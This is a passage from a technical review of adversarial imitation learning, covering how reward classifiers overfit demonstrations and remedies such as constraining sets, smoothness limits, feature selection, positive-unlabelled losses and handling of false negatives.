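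Replaying demonstrations can also hurt the agent's performance. Orsini and colleagues found that adding even one expert step for every 256 agent steps made the agent significantly worse on a simulated humanoid. They suspect the classifier overfits the demonstrations and so rewards them too highly.

### Constraining sets

To stop the classifier from using irrelevant features, Żołna and colleagues train it not to separate examples that differ only in those features. The procedure has four steps:

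1. Collect two constraining sets. One holds the first ten images of each demonstration and the other holds the first ten images of each agent episode. The arm has hardly moved by then, so whatever separates the two sets, such as the block layout or the gripper's colour, must be irrelevant.
2. Draw a training batch of ordinary expert and agent images, $s_E$ and $s_A$, and a second batch from the constraining sets, $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$.
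3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the second batch, counting the expert and agent images equally.
4. If that accuracy is at least one half, update the classifier to do better on the ordinary batch and worse on the constraining batch. If it is below one half, use only the ordinary batch.

With $G(s_E, s_A)$ for the usual objective, the sum of $\ln D$ over expert images and $\ln(1-D)$ over agent images, the classifier maximises

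$$G(s_E, s_A) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E, \hat s_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\right] G(\hat s_E, \hat s_A),$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The condition matters because a classifier that got every constraining image wrong would still be using the irrelevant features, only with the labels reversed. And since the extra blocks mostly stay where they are while the arm works, a classifier that has unlearned their positions in the first ten images cannot easily use them in later ones.

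With this change, the training and held-out demonstrations received similar scores throughout training. The agent did better than the human demonstrators on the task with extra blocks and when the expert's gripper had a different colour. It also reached expert level on lifting, two stacking tasks and an insertion task, which had no deliberately added distractions.

Someone must choose images that differ only in irrelevant features, though no one has to list those features. Using 1 to 20 early images worked, and results gradually worsened beyond 20, presumably because later images begin to show the task. In the one task where both were tested, images from a random policy run in both the expert's and the agent's set-up worked about as well as early images. Neither kind of image captures differences that appear only during purposeful movement, such as an operator's habit of carrying the arm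 unusually high.

The method also relied on data augmentation, which alters each training image at random to make its exact pixels harder to memorise. Żołna and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, added noise and sometimes dropped one of the cameras. The table shows approximate rewards, out of 200, at the best point in the first 12 hours of training. All of these runs ended episodes early to keep successful behaviour out of the agent's data.

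| Task | Classifier training | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Ordinary | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | Constraining sets | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Ordinary | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Constraining sets | 180 | 10 |

Augmentation does little for the ordinary classifier when there are extra blocks, since a darker or slightly cropped image still shows where the blocks are. But constraining sets fail in this setting without augmentation, perhaps because the classifier memorises the individual constraining images and still uses block positions to classify the rest.

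### Smoother classifiers

Several other remedies limit how much the score can differ between similar inputs. A function $f$ is Lipschitz-continuous if some constant $K$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. Suppose that $f$ is the classifier's log-odds, $K$ is 1, and one of the agent's states lies at a distance of 0.1 from a demonstrated state. The log-odds can differ by at most 0.1, so if the agent's state scores 0.50, the demonstrated state scores at most 0.52. The classifier can no longer single out that demonstration.

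A gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the classifier's output by adding a term to the loss that grows with the output's slope, often the average of $\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2$ over the training data. It limits the slope only around the inputs where training applies it. Spectral normalisation instead rescales each layer so that the layer cannot magnify differences between its inputs.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, conclude that agents learning from stored experience need a limit on how sharply the reward varies to learn anything, at least on affordable hardware. As part of their argument, they show that without such a limit, variation in the agent's estimates of the future return of each state and action can compound from step to step and explode. In their experiments, classifiers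 without a limit did worst and those with a gradient penalty did best.

Orsini and colleagues compared seven kinds of regularisation in a much larger study. Spectral normalisation did best overall, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, often did just as well. On the easier tasks, agents did very well with no explicit regularisation. Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also indirectly make a network smoother. That explains why the methods often perform equally well, but not why the easier tasks needed none of them, so calling smoothness "necessary" looks too strong for those tasks.

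The Atari results of Chirra and colleagues are even less favourable to regularisation. With the softplus reward, weight decay scored 0.76, a gradient penalty 0.73 and spectral normalisation 0.32, all below the 0.85 reached without regularisation. Poor tuning may account for some of the drop, because the settings came from a study of simulated robots by Orsini and colleagues, which found that the best regularisation depends strongly on the classifier's learning rate. The same study found that the classifier's best learning rate could be several hundred times lower than the agent's. Slow training also helps keep a classifier from fitting its data too closely.

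Smoothing remains common in practice. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) treats spectral normalisation as a well-known technique and reports that it seemed to make training more stable. Weight decay played no part in the simulated results but seemed to help on a real robot, though neither observation comes from a rigorous test.

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, train the classifier towards the warranted score more directly. Their classifier separates expert data from a much larger pool of data of unknown quality. For each state and action, they estimate the probability density under the expert data, $p_E$, and under the pool, $p_S$. Each estimate multiplies the density of the state, from a statistical model fitted to the data, by the probability of the action under a policy cloned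 from the same data. They then estimate the warranted score as $\hat D = 1/(1 + p_S/p_E)$ and add its squared difference from the classifier's score, $(D-\hat D)^2$, to the loss, with a weight that shrinks during training. With this term, the classifier's loss on evaluation data fell faster and more steadily, especially when expert demonstrations were scarce. But the estimates rest on the same few demonstrations as the classifier, so they can be wrong in the same direction. Still, they come from outside the classifier, unlike pseudo-labels, which a classifier assigns to data and then trains on. Pan and colleagues report that co-training, in which classifiers label data for each other, only partly reduces the overconfidence that pseudo-labels cause.

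### What smoothing leaves in place

Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose inputs are quantities such as joint angles and speeds, which contain little irrelevant detail. For camera images, Żołna and colleagues argue that no general-purpose restriction can solve the problem of the extra blocks. The classifier has to read the red block's position from the image to give an informative reward, and the positions of the other blocks are the same kind of information.

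A rough calculation supports this explanation. The two extra blocks have four coordinates in total. If 100 demonstrations spread evenly over four dimensions, they provide only about three values per coordinate, which leaves gaps of about 11 cm on a work area 35 cm wide. A new layout is therefore typically several centimetres from the nearest recorded one. Lifting the red block moves it by a similar distance, so any limit on the classifier's slope that lets it reward the lift also lets it memorise the layouts. Spectral normalisation, which limits the slope, helped slightly in the reported experiments but still failed with the extra blocks.

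More demonstrations would fill in the gaps between layouts and make memorising harder, but the classifier could still identify expert behaviour by the colour of the expert's gripper.

Strongly restricting the classifier may even make matters worse. Blondé and colleagues list an information bottleneck among the remedies for overfitting. It limits how much information about each input can pass through the classifier. The classifier then keeps the features that separate the expert from the agent using the least information. Early in training, these may be the grip and the lift, but once the agent behaves almost like the expert, the classifier could well rely on the gripper's colour. Żołna and colleagues raise the same objection to strong regularisation in general. Blondé and colleagues also list adding random noise to the expert's label, which keeps scores away from 1 without affecting which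 features the classifier uses, and treating the agent's runs as unlabelled instead of negative.

Żołna and colleagues tried a cruder restriction that did help with the extra blocks. They put a very small classifier on top of an image network with random, untrained weights, from which the block positions are harder to extract. Combined with episodes that ended early, this beat behavioural cloning but did clearly worse than constraining sets.

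### Giving the classifier fewer features

A more selective approach is to remove irrelevant information before it reaches the classifier. Wiliński and colleagues give their classifier only eight numbers per answer, together with their squares and pairwise products. With 45 adjustable parameters and 2,000 demonstrations per classifier in the main experiments, it cannot memorise individual answers. They prove that this classifier can do no better than score everything one half if and only if the averages of all those quantities are the same for the expert and the agent.

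In practice, the classifier lost confidence as the agent improved. Wiliński and colleagues used held-out data to measure the probability that a randomly chosen expert answer scores higher than a randomly chosen agent answer. During training, this probability fell from 0.83 to 0.68 on one dataset and from 0.72 to 0.64 on another. For a second language model, the probability stayed near 0.8, but that model's answers had barely become more similar to the demonstrations, so a high value was warranted.

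Even a short list of features can include a misleading one. Length was one of the eight features, and the classifier had learned to score longer answers higher. When the researchers froze the classifier, the agent's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 532 in the demonstrations. By then the classifier scored the agent's answers above the expert's about 92% of the time. Refitting the classifier during training kept the average near 648 tokens. The trained model's answers beat the original model's in 58% of comparisons with the frozen classifier, 84% with a frozen classifier that ignored length, and 86% with the refitted one.

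Length also caused problems when Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories. A classifier that received whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories varied widely during training. When the classifier instead received another language model's short descriptions of features such as plot, style and tone, training was steadier and the reward for story quality was higher. For bug fixes, they removed the model's written reasoning before classification. The human fixes contained no reasoning, so leaving it in would have let the classifier identify every one of the model's answers.

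Giving the classifier only the expert's states, without the actions, can also help in robotics. Orsini and colleagues got better results this way when they used human demonstrations of opening a door with a simulated hand.

Choosing features, however, brings back some of the work that demonstrations were meant to save. Damani and colleagues describe this choice as a way to add domain knowledge, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot capture anything the features leave out.

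### Replacing the recordings with a live expert

A classifier can memorise 100 recordings. In the two-policy method of Zhang and colleagues, the policy that follows the recorded motion serves as the expert and produces new runs throughout training, so the classifier can't memorise the expert data.

The two-policy method also removes an irrelevant difference between the two sides of the data, because both come from the same simulated robot and obey the same physics. When software transfers a recording of a person's movements to a robot's body, the feet often slide or sink into the ground. A simulated robot cannot reproduce these errors, so a classifier can use them to recognise the recording however well the agent moves.

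Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of expert data on 12 motion clips: the transferred recording, a single run saved from a trained tracking policy, and the live policy. They measured the gap between the classifier's average log-odds for the expert and for the agent. The live policy gave the smallest gap on all 12 clips, but it brought the agent closer to the reference motion than the transferred recording did on only 7. The saved run brought the agent closer than the recording did on 6, and gave the most accurate cartwheels and kicks of the three. The gaps are only roughly comparable because each method trains its own classifier. Still, making the expert and agent harder to tell apart narrowed the gap much more reliably than it improved the behaviour.

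A further test varied the randomness of the expert policy's actions and kept the agent's fixed at a standard deviation of 0.05. When the expert had no randomness, the average log-odds for the expert and the agent converged and then rapidly diverged, and the classifier relied on a few features. A policy without randomness visits a narrow set of states, which makes it almost as easy to recognise as a recording. The classifier's loss came closest to its ideal value when both standard deviations were 0.05, but the agent copied the motion best when the expert's was 0.03 and the classifier could still tell the two apart a little. When the expert's standard deviation was 0.1, the expert failed every time.

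Zhang and colleagues still use a gradient penalty and a little weight decay. Their method also requires an expert that can act during training, so they train one by rewarding a policy for following the recording frame by frame. This suits a fixed motion such as a cartwheel, but not a task where a block starts in a new place each time, because the recorded movements would end in the wrong spot.

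## When the agent's successes are labelled as failures

Smoother classifiers, fewer input features and live experts all leave the training labels unchanged, so the expert's examples are still labelled 1 and the agent's are still labelled 0. Once the agent begins to succeed, some of the examples labelled 0 show the task done properly. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna and colleagues call these examples false negatives. They noticed that adversarial imitation works well at first but tends to become unstable when the agent reaches a high success rate, and they suspected that the labels were the cause.

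The labelling rule remains in use because it protects against policies that exploit a fixed classifier. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes software for training real robots, and one of its reward options adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's negative examples.

### From wrong labels to a worse policy

The argument against the rule runs as follows:

1. A label records who acted, so every agent run gets a 0 whatever happened in it.
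2. As the agent improves, more of the runs labelled 0 are successes.
3. Success then hardly separates the two classes, and the classifier can lower its loss much further only by using features that have nothing to do with the task.
4. A classifier that relies on such features gives the agent's successes low scores, in the extreme case as low as its failures.
5. The agent gains little by succeeding, so its behaviour stops improving or gets worse.

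An ideal classifier would still rank success above failure. In the block example, if the agent's success rate is $p$, it gives a score of $1/(1+p)$ to a success and 0 to a failure.

In that calculation, the classifier's only input is the outcome of each run. Suppose it can also recognise the expert's recordings, for instance by the blocks' starting positions. The successes it recognises occur only in the expert's data and should score 1, while the others occur only in the agent's data, so the formula gives them $0/(0+p) = 0$, the same score as a failure. These scores fit the training data perfectly but don't distinguish the agent's successes from its failures. With few demonstrations and a flexible network, training can get close to this result.

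Removing the agent's successes from the negatives would help even if the classifier could still recognise every recording. No training example would then label a new success 0. The score for a new success would depend on how the network generalises, and a new success usually looks more like the demonstrations than like a failure.

### Removing the successes

Żołna and colleagues tested this in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions and sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it. In the GoToLocal task, the agent must go to a named object, such as a yellow key. In PickupLoc, the instruction can also describe where the object was relative to the agent's starting position. In PutNextLocal, the agent must put one object next to another. The classifier takes the instruction and the whole run as input, and the agent receives its score as a single reward at the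 end.

Their diagnostic tool, oracle filtering, uses the environment's true reward to find the agent's successful runs and removes them from the classifier's negative examples. The agent still learns only from the classifier's score. For each task, the largest set has as many demonstrations as behavioural cloning needed to exceed 99% success, and the other two sets are 8 and 64 times smaller. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows results for a fix that doesn't need the true reward.

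| Task | Demonstrations (approx.) | Cloning | Ordinary adversarial | Oracle filtering | Wrong instructions and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 2,000 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GoToLocal | 15,600 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| GoToLocal | 125,000 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| PickupLoc | 5,500 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| PickupLoc | 44,000 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
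| PickupLoc | 354,000 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal | 3,900 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| PutNextLocal | 31,000 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| PutNextLocal | 250,000 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

With the smallest sets of demonstrations, filtering raised success from 52.3% to 99.5% on GoToLocal and from 60.4% to 98.2% on PickupLoc. Ordinary adversarial training did worse than behavioural cloning on both tasks.

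The gain shrinks sharply as the number of demonstrations grows. On GoToLocal it falls from 47 percentage points to 13 and then to 1, and the other two tasks follow the same pattern. The ideal score of a success cannot explain this, because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. Memorising, however, gets harder with more demonstrations, which supports the view that false negatives harm training mainly because the classifier overfits a small data set.

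Oracle filtering can help diagnose the problem but is not a practical fix, since anyone who had the true reward could train the agent on it directly. Filtering also leaves only certain failures as negatives, so the classifier effectively learns to tell success from failure. The gain therefore shows how much correct labels help, but not how much of the harm came from memorising and how much from other effects of the wrong labels.

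The exact figures are also uncertain. A short version of the study, *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning (Student Abstract)* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020), reports that filtering raised success from 64.6% to 99.5% on GoToLocal with the smallest set, and from 30.7% to 84.2% on PutNextLocal, where the longer paper reports a rise from 26.9% to 66.7%. Success rose in every case. Filtering helped even when the only instruction was to go to a red ball, raising success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set.

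### Wrong instructions as negatives

The cure exploits the fact that a run succeeds or fails only relative to an instruction. Żołna and colleagues train the classifier like this:

1. Collect all the instructions that occur in the demonstrations.
2. Take an agent run and swap its instruction for a different one, drawn at random. A run that went to the yellow key might now carry an instruction to go to a red ball.
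3. Label the mismatched pair 0. Label each demonstration 1, with its own instruction.
4. To compute the reward, score the agent's run with its original instruction.

The zero labels are now nearly always right, because a run that carries out one instruction rarely carries out another. But the classifier never trains on an agent's run paired with the instruction the agent was following, so its scores for such pairs can be inaccurate in ways the agent learns to exploit. Some of the new negatives are also too easy. If the instruction mentions a red ball and the room has none, the classifier can detect the mismatch from the first image without learning anything about behaviour.

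A second classifier therefore judges whether a run is finished. Its positive examples are complete demonstrations, and its negative examples are the same demonstrations cut off early, both paired with the original instruction. None of its data comes from the agent, so the agent's progress cannot make its labels wrong. The agent's reward is the average of the two classifiers' rewards.

With the smallest sets of demonstrations, using wrong instructions alone gave 90.3% on GoToLocal, 89.5% on PickupLoc and 91.4% on PutNextLocal. Adding the detector for finished runs raised these to 98.9%, 96.5% and 98.2%.

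Żołna and colleagues also tried replacing the detector with an ordinary expert-versus-agent classifier that ignores the instruction. This brought back the false negatives, and success fell to 64.2% on GoToLocal and 59.4% on PutNextLocal. The result further supports the argument because nothing in the comparison uses the true reward.

Leaving the agent's runs out of the classifier's training data did not work reliably. When the classifier's only negatives were demonstrations with wrong instructions, and there was no detector, success on PutNextLocal was 53.1% with the full set of demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for ordinary adversarial training. Żołna and colleagues think the agent exploited a classifier that had never trained on its behaviour.

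On PutNextLocal with the smallest set, wrong instructions and the detector together beat oracle filtering by more than 30 points, so they must do something besides removing false negatives. A likely benefit is that the classifier has to compare the run with the instruction and can't separate the two classes just by recognising the expert's style.

The method needs a task with many possible goals. If a robot only ever lifts one block, there is no other instruction to use as the wrong one. For the red ball task, Żołna and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the wider GoToLocal task, which includes it, and reached 98.9% with the smallest set. An engineer could similarly collect demonstrations of lifting several different blocks, but this would mean demonstrating tasks that nobody needs.

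The results also depend on letting the agent end its own runs with a special "done" action, which the researchers added to the end of every demonstration. Without it, the success rate with the middle-sized sets fell from above 99% on all three tasks to 63.8%, 47.3% and 15.9%. All the tests were in small grid worlds.

### Treating the agent's runs as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, use a method that needs only one goal. They argue that people who supply demonstrations usually want the task done, so the classifier should separate success from failure. The demonstrations are successes, but the agent's runs are an unsorted mixture of successes and failures, so the classifier should treat them as unlabelled.

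Suppose first that someone had sorted them. Let $q$ be the share of successes in the agent's pool of runs, and write $\mathbb{E}_S$ and $\mathbb{E}_F$ for averages over successes and failures. The natural loss is

$$q\,\mathbb{E}_S[-\ln D] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_F[-\ln(1-D)].$$

The second term needs examples of failure, which are not available separately. But the pool is a mixture of successes and failures in known proportions, so any average over the pool, $\mathbb{E}_A$, splits into two parts:

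$$\mathbb{E}_A[-\ln(1-D)] = q\,\mathbb{E}_S[-\ln(1-D)] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_F[-\ln(1-D)].$$

Rearranging gives the missing term as a difference between two averages that one can compute. With the demonstrations standing in for successes in general ($\mathbb{E}_E$), the loss becomes

$$q\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\ln D] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_A[-\ln(1-D)] - q\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\ln(1-D)]\Big).$$

The agent's runs still count as negatives, but the last term subtracts the expected contribution of the successes among them. This correction is right on average if $q$ is the true share of successes in those runs and the agent's successes look like the expert's.

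A flexible network can defeat this loss. The two expert terms add up to $-q$ times the average log-odds of the demonstrations, which has no lower limit. If the network recognises a recording, raising that recording's log-odds from 5 to 10 keeps lowering the loss, and no agent example pulls in the other direction. The bracket then becomes negative, although it is supposed to estimate a loss on failures, and a loss of this kind cannot be below zero. The non-negative form puts a floor under it:

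$$q\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\ln D] + \max\Big(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_A[-\ln(1-D)] - q\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\ln(1-D)]\Big).$$

The constant $\beta \ge 0$ allows for chance variation between small batches of data. Xu and Denil set it to zero in their imitation experiments. When the bracket falls below the floor, their algorithm reverses the direction of its update to the classifier in order to raise the bracket.

Because $-\ln(1-D)$ is also the softplus reward, the floor with $\beta = 0$ requires the agent's average reward to be at least $q$ times the average reward of the demonstrations. Suppose a classifier gives every demonstration 0.99 and every agent run 0.01. The average rewards are then 4.61 and 0.01, which violates the floor for $q = 0.5$, so the next updates bring the two averages closer together. The loss doesn't determine which agent runs gain reward. Xu and Denil acknowledge that this depends on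 how the network happens to generalise.

### When the assumed share is wrong

The true share of successes, $p$, rises during training, while Xu and Denil keep $q$ fixed. For a classifier that receives only the outcome of each run, the terms that involve a success add up to

$$-q\ln D - (p-q)\ln(1-D).$$

Ordinary training treats the agent's successes as negatives with weight $p$, and the new loss reduces that weight to $p - q$. If $p \ge q$, the loss is minimized when successes score $D = q/p$ and failures still score 0.

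| True share of successes, $p$ | Ordinary ideal score of a success | With $q=0.5$ | With $q=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | not defined |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With $q = 0.5$, the benefit is greatest in the middle of training, when half of the agent's runs succeed. It nearly disappears at a success rate of 90%, and at 100% the score is the same as the ordinary ideal. Fixing the share at one half therefore improves the ideal score least when false negatives are most common. A higher $q$ would help more at that point but would cause problems earlier in training.

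When $p$ is below $q$, the formula has no minimum at any score below 1, and only the floor stops the loss from falling without limit. If an agent always fails, $q = 0.5$ and demonstrations score 0.99, the bracket stays negative until the failures score about 0.90. The reversed updates can therefore raise the scores of failures that should score 0. Setting the assumed share too high gives failures undeserved credit, while setting it too low leaves many successes labelled as failures.

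Xu and Denil saw both errors when they varied $q$ on a simulated arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object. At the end of training, they tested each classifier on held-out demonstrations and on a separate set of failed runs. The classifiers tended to label everything a failure when $q$ was low and everything a success when it was high. At $q = 0.5$, the classifier labelled both sets correctly and the agent performed best.

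The best value of $q$ differed between tasks: 0.25 for a simple walking robot, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking one cube on another. If $q$ were a good estimate of the share of successes, we would expect the easy walking task to have the highest value, but it had the lowest. Instead, $q$ seems to work as a general setting for how highly the classifier scores the agent's behaviour. Xu and Denil found $q$ by search and say that holding it fixed is not strictly correct. They suggest raising it on a schedule or estimating it during training.

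### Scores on training and held-out demonstrations

In Xu and Denil's experiments, the classifiers received only camera images, while the policies received exact positions and speeds. A trained policy served as the expert and supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. On walking, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, adversarial imitation learned nothing without data augmentation. It worked with augmentation, but agents trained with the non-negative loss learned faster and ended near expert level. On stacking, the ordinary classifier began to overfit after 10 million steps. The non-negative version did much better but did not match the expert.

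On the lifting task, the ordinary classifier accepted its training demonstrations as successes throughout, but it accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out demonstrations as the agent improved. With the non-negative loss and $q = 0.5$, the classifier kept accepting 100% of both. Both classifiers rejected nearly all of the held-out failures, so the new loss had not just made the classifier accept more of everything.

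The new classifier accepted a growing share of the agent's own states during training, and that share settled near one half. Xu and Denil take this as a correct estimate of the share of successes. But the loss already assumes a share of one half, so the match is weak evidence that half of the pool of agent states was successful. The pool also contains runs from earlier in training and the opening moments of good runs, when the object is still on the table.

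In another test, the classifier could use an irrelevant feature to tell the demonstrations from the agent's attempts, because the demonstrations showed the arm among 5 cm cubes while the agent practised among longer blocks. The non-negative loss still beat ordinary training. The loss's floor probably explains this, because it stops the classifier from giving the demonstrations high scores and the agent's whole pool low ones, whatever feature separates them. A mixed pool can't explain it, since none of the agent's successes looks exactly like a demonstration.

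An independent comparison by Orsini and colleagues is less favourable to positive-unlabelled learning. Across ten control tasks, spectral normalisation was among the best forms of regularisation on all but the two with human demonstrations, where positive-unlabelled learning did better. Those two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, are arguably the closest to the intended use. An assumed share of 0.7 worked well on most tasks.

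Some of their other results fit the theory poorly. The version with a floor was better on the simulated walking robots, but the version without one was much better on the hand tasks. Making the classifier learn very slowly also improved performance greatly, as it did without regularisation. Evidently, changing the loss doesn't remove the need to prevent overfitting.

### Runs collected in advance

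The assumption of a constant share makes more sense when the agent collects no new data. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, 2020) use a fixed archive of 8,000 runs for each of four simulated robot-arm tasks. They select 161 to 298 successful runs per task as demonstrations and treat the rest as unlabelled. They then train a classifier with the positive-unlabelled loss and use it to score every state in the archive. These scores are the rewards for an agent that learns only from the archive.

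The classifier trains on only half of the unlabelled runs to prevent overconfident scores, while the policy learns from all of them. The classifier scores the other half without having trained on any label for those runs.

The table gives average returns on two of the tasks, sliding an object and stacking a banana. Flat rewards are 1 for every state in a demonstration and 0 for every other state, as they would be from a completely overfitted classifier.

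| Source of the reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rewards | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier, ordinary loss | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier, constraining sets | 224 | 178 |
| Classifier, positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The positive-unlabelled loss beat the ordinary loss on both tasks, though on the sliding task the agent still earned only about two-thirds as much as it did with the true reward. Constraining sets, which stop the classifier from separating early images, did slightly better on one task and much worse on the other.

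Żołna and colleagues set $q$ to 0.5 for every task, although only about a quarter of the robot runs in the archive were successful. The method evidently tolerates a large error in $q$. In another experiment, they doubled the archives for four simulated control tasks by adding only poor runs. This lowered the true share of successes further, but they kept $q$ at 0.5. Returns rose by 10% and 1% on two tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. Cloning the whole archive gave worse results than before on all four.

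Later methods for learning from stored data use the same loss. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) uses it to avoid treating expert-quality steps in a mixed data set as negatives, and *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the non-negative form. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) learns short skills from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of general ones, then uses them to speed up later training.

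### Discarding the highest-scored states

A cruder method is to guess which of the agent's states are successes and leave them out of the negative examples. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to arrange coloured blocks on a 5-by-5 grid according to 990 instructions. The classifier scores whether a state satisfies an instruction, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step where the score is above one half. Before each classifier update, the algorithm ranks a batch of the agent's states by score, discards the highest-scoring ones as possible successes and uses the rest as negatives.

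Keeping only the lowest-scored 25% of the agent's states as negatives worked best, with a success rate of 99.5%. With larger shares, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps, and the classifier's accuracy followed the same pattern. The proportion of successful states may explain this. Runs lasted 30 steps, so an agent that reached its goal in 8 steps and stayed there would spend 73% of its time in successful states. Discarding the highest-scored 75% of states would remove all the successful ones if the ranking were perfect, while discarding 50% would leave many of them as negatives.

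Bahdanau and colleagues compared the classifier's rewards with the true ones and found that it rewarded more failures when they kept too many negatives. It rarely missed a success, which is the error that the argument about false negatives predicts, and its error rate on successes stayed below 3% throughout. Perhaps the successes left among the negatives crowded out the failures from which the classifier would have learned what to reject.

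A state with a high score may be a real success, or it may be a failure that the classifier has scored wrongly. Discarding the top scores can therefore also remove the most useful negatives in the batch. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that this happens when too few negatives are kept, and they recommend tuning the share kept for each task.

Singh and colleagues instead show these states to a person. At fixed intervals, their system presents the state with the highest score since the last question, and the person says whether it is a success. They first tried presenting the states where the classifier was least certain, but this worked less well because the agent is trained to reach high-scoring states, so the harmful errors occur among those. In simulation, starting from ten images of the goal, agents trained with this method opened a cabinet door in nearly 100% of attempts across five training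 runs, while some of the runs without questions failed. When the person confirms a success, the system adds the image to the positives but also leaves it in the pool from which it draws negatives, so the classifier can still train on the same image with both labels.

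## How wrong labels accumulate over rounds of training

When an algorithm discards the agent's highest-scored states, the classifier's next training data depends on its own scores. A wrong score can then produce a wrong label, which the classifier trains on in the next round. In papers on imitation learning, "compounding errors" usually refers to a different problem, in which a copied policy drifts further from the expert during a single episode.

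### Drift within an episode

Suppose a robot arm trained by behavioural cloning chooses a wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. If each mistake affected only its own step, an episode of $T$ steps would contain about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. But a cloned policy that leaves the demonstrated states tends to keep making mistakes. The first mistake has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of happening at any given step and can spoil all the remaining steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread.

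Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that on some problems the total loss does grow in proportion to $T^2$. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what the expert would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. The loss then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Syed and Schapire prove a related quadratic bound for cloning in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, which also covers experts who sometimes act at random.

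Continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot's joints, can make the drift far worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in systems where small disturbances die out. The result applies when the expert and the learner both follow smooth, deterministic policies and the learner cannot practise. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, and widely spread demonstrations can also prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

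Rewards from a classifier reduce this kind of drift because the agent practises and is scored in the states it reaches itself. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) bounded how much less return an imitator can earn than the expert. Their bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for cloning and with $1/(1-\gamma)$ for adversarial imitation. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 10,000 and 100. The bound for adversarial imitation assumes that training has already brought the agent's occupancy measure close to the expert's, which a classifier trained on wrong labels may prevent.

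Drift ends with the episode because the next one begins from a normal starting state, but a wrong label can stay in the training data for the rest of training. DAgger also retrains over many rounds on a growing data set, but the expert supplies every label, so the learner's mistakes in one round cannot corrupt the labels in the next. Errors build up from round to round only if the labels depend on the model that is trained on them.

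### Learning from one's own labels

Self-training is a common way to use unlabelled data. A classifier learns from a few labelled examples, then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled ones and trains on those as well. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define confirmation bias as overfitting to the wrong pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. The network becomes more confident in its mistakes, which are then harder to correct.

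Suppose a classifier gives a clumsy grip a score of 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the grip's pseudo-label is 1. The loss pushes the log-odds up in proportion to the difference between the label and the score, which is 0.4 here. The pseudo-label is still 1 when the score reaches 0.9, so the classifier has become overconfident about this grip without receiving any new evidence. If the pseudo-label were 0.6, the same as the original score, training would leave the mistake unchanged.

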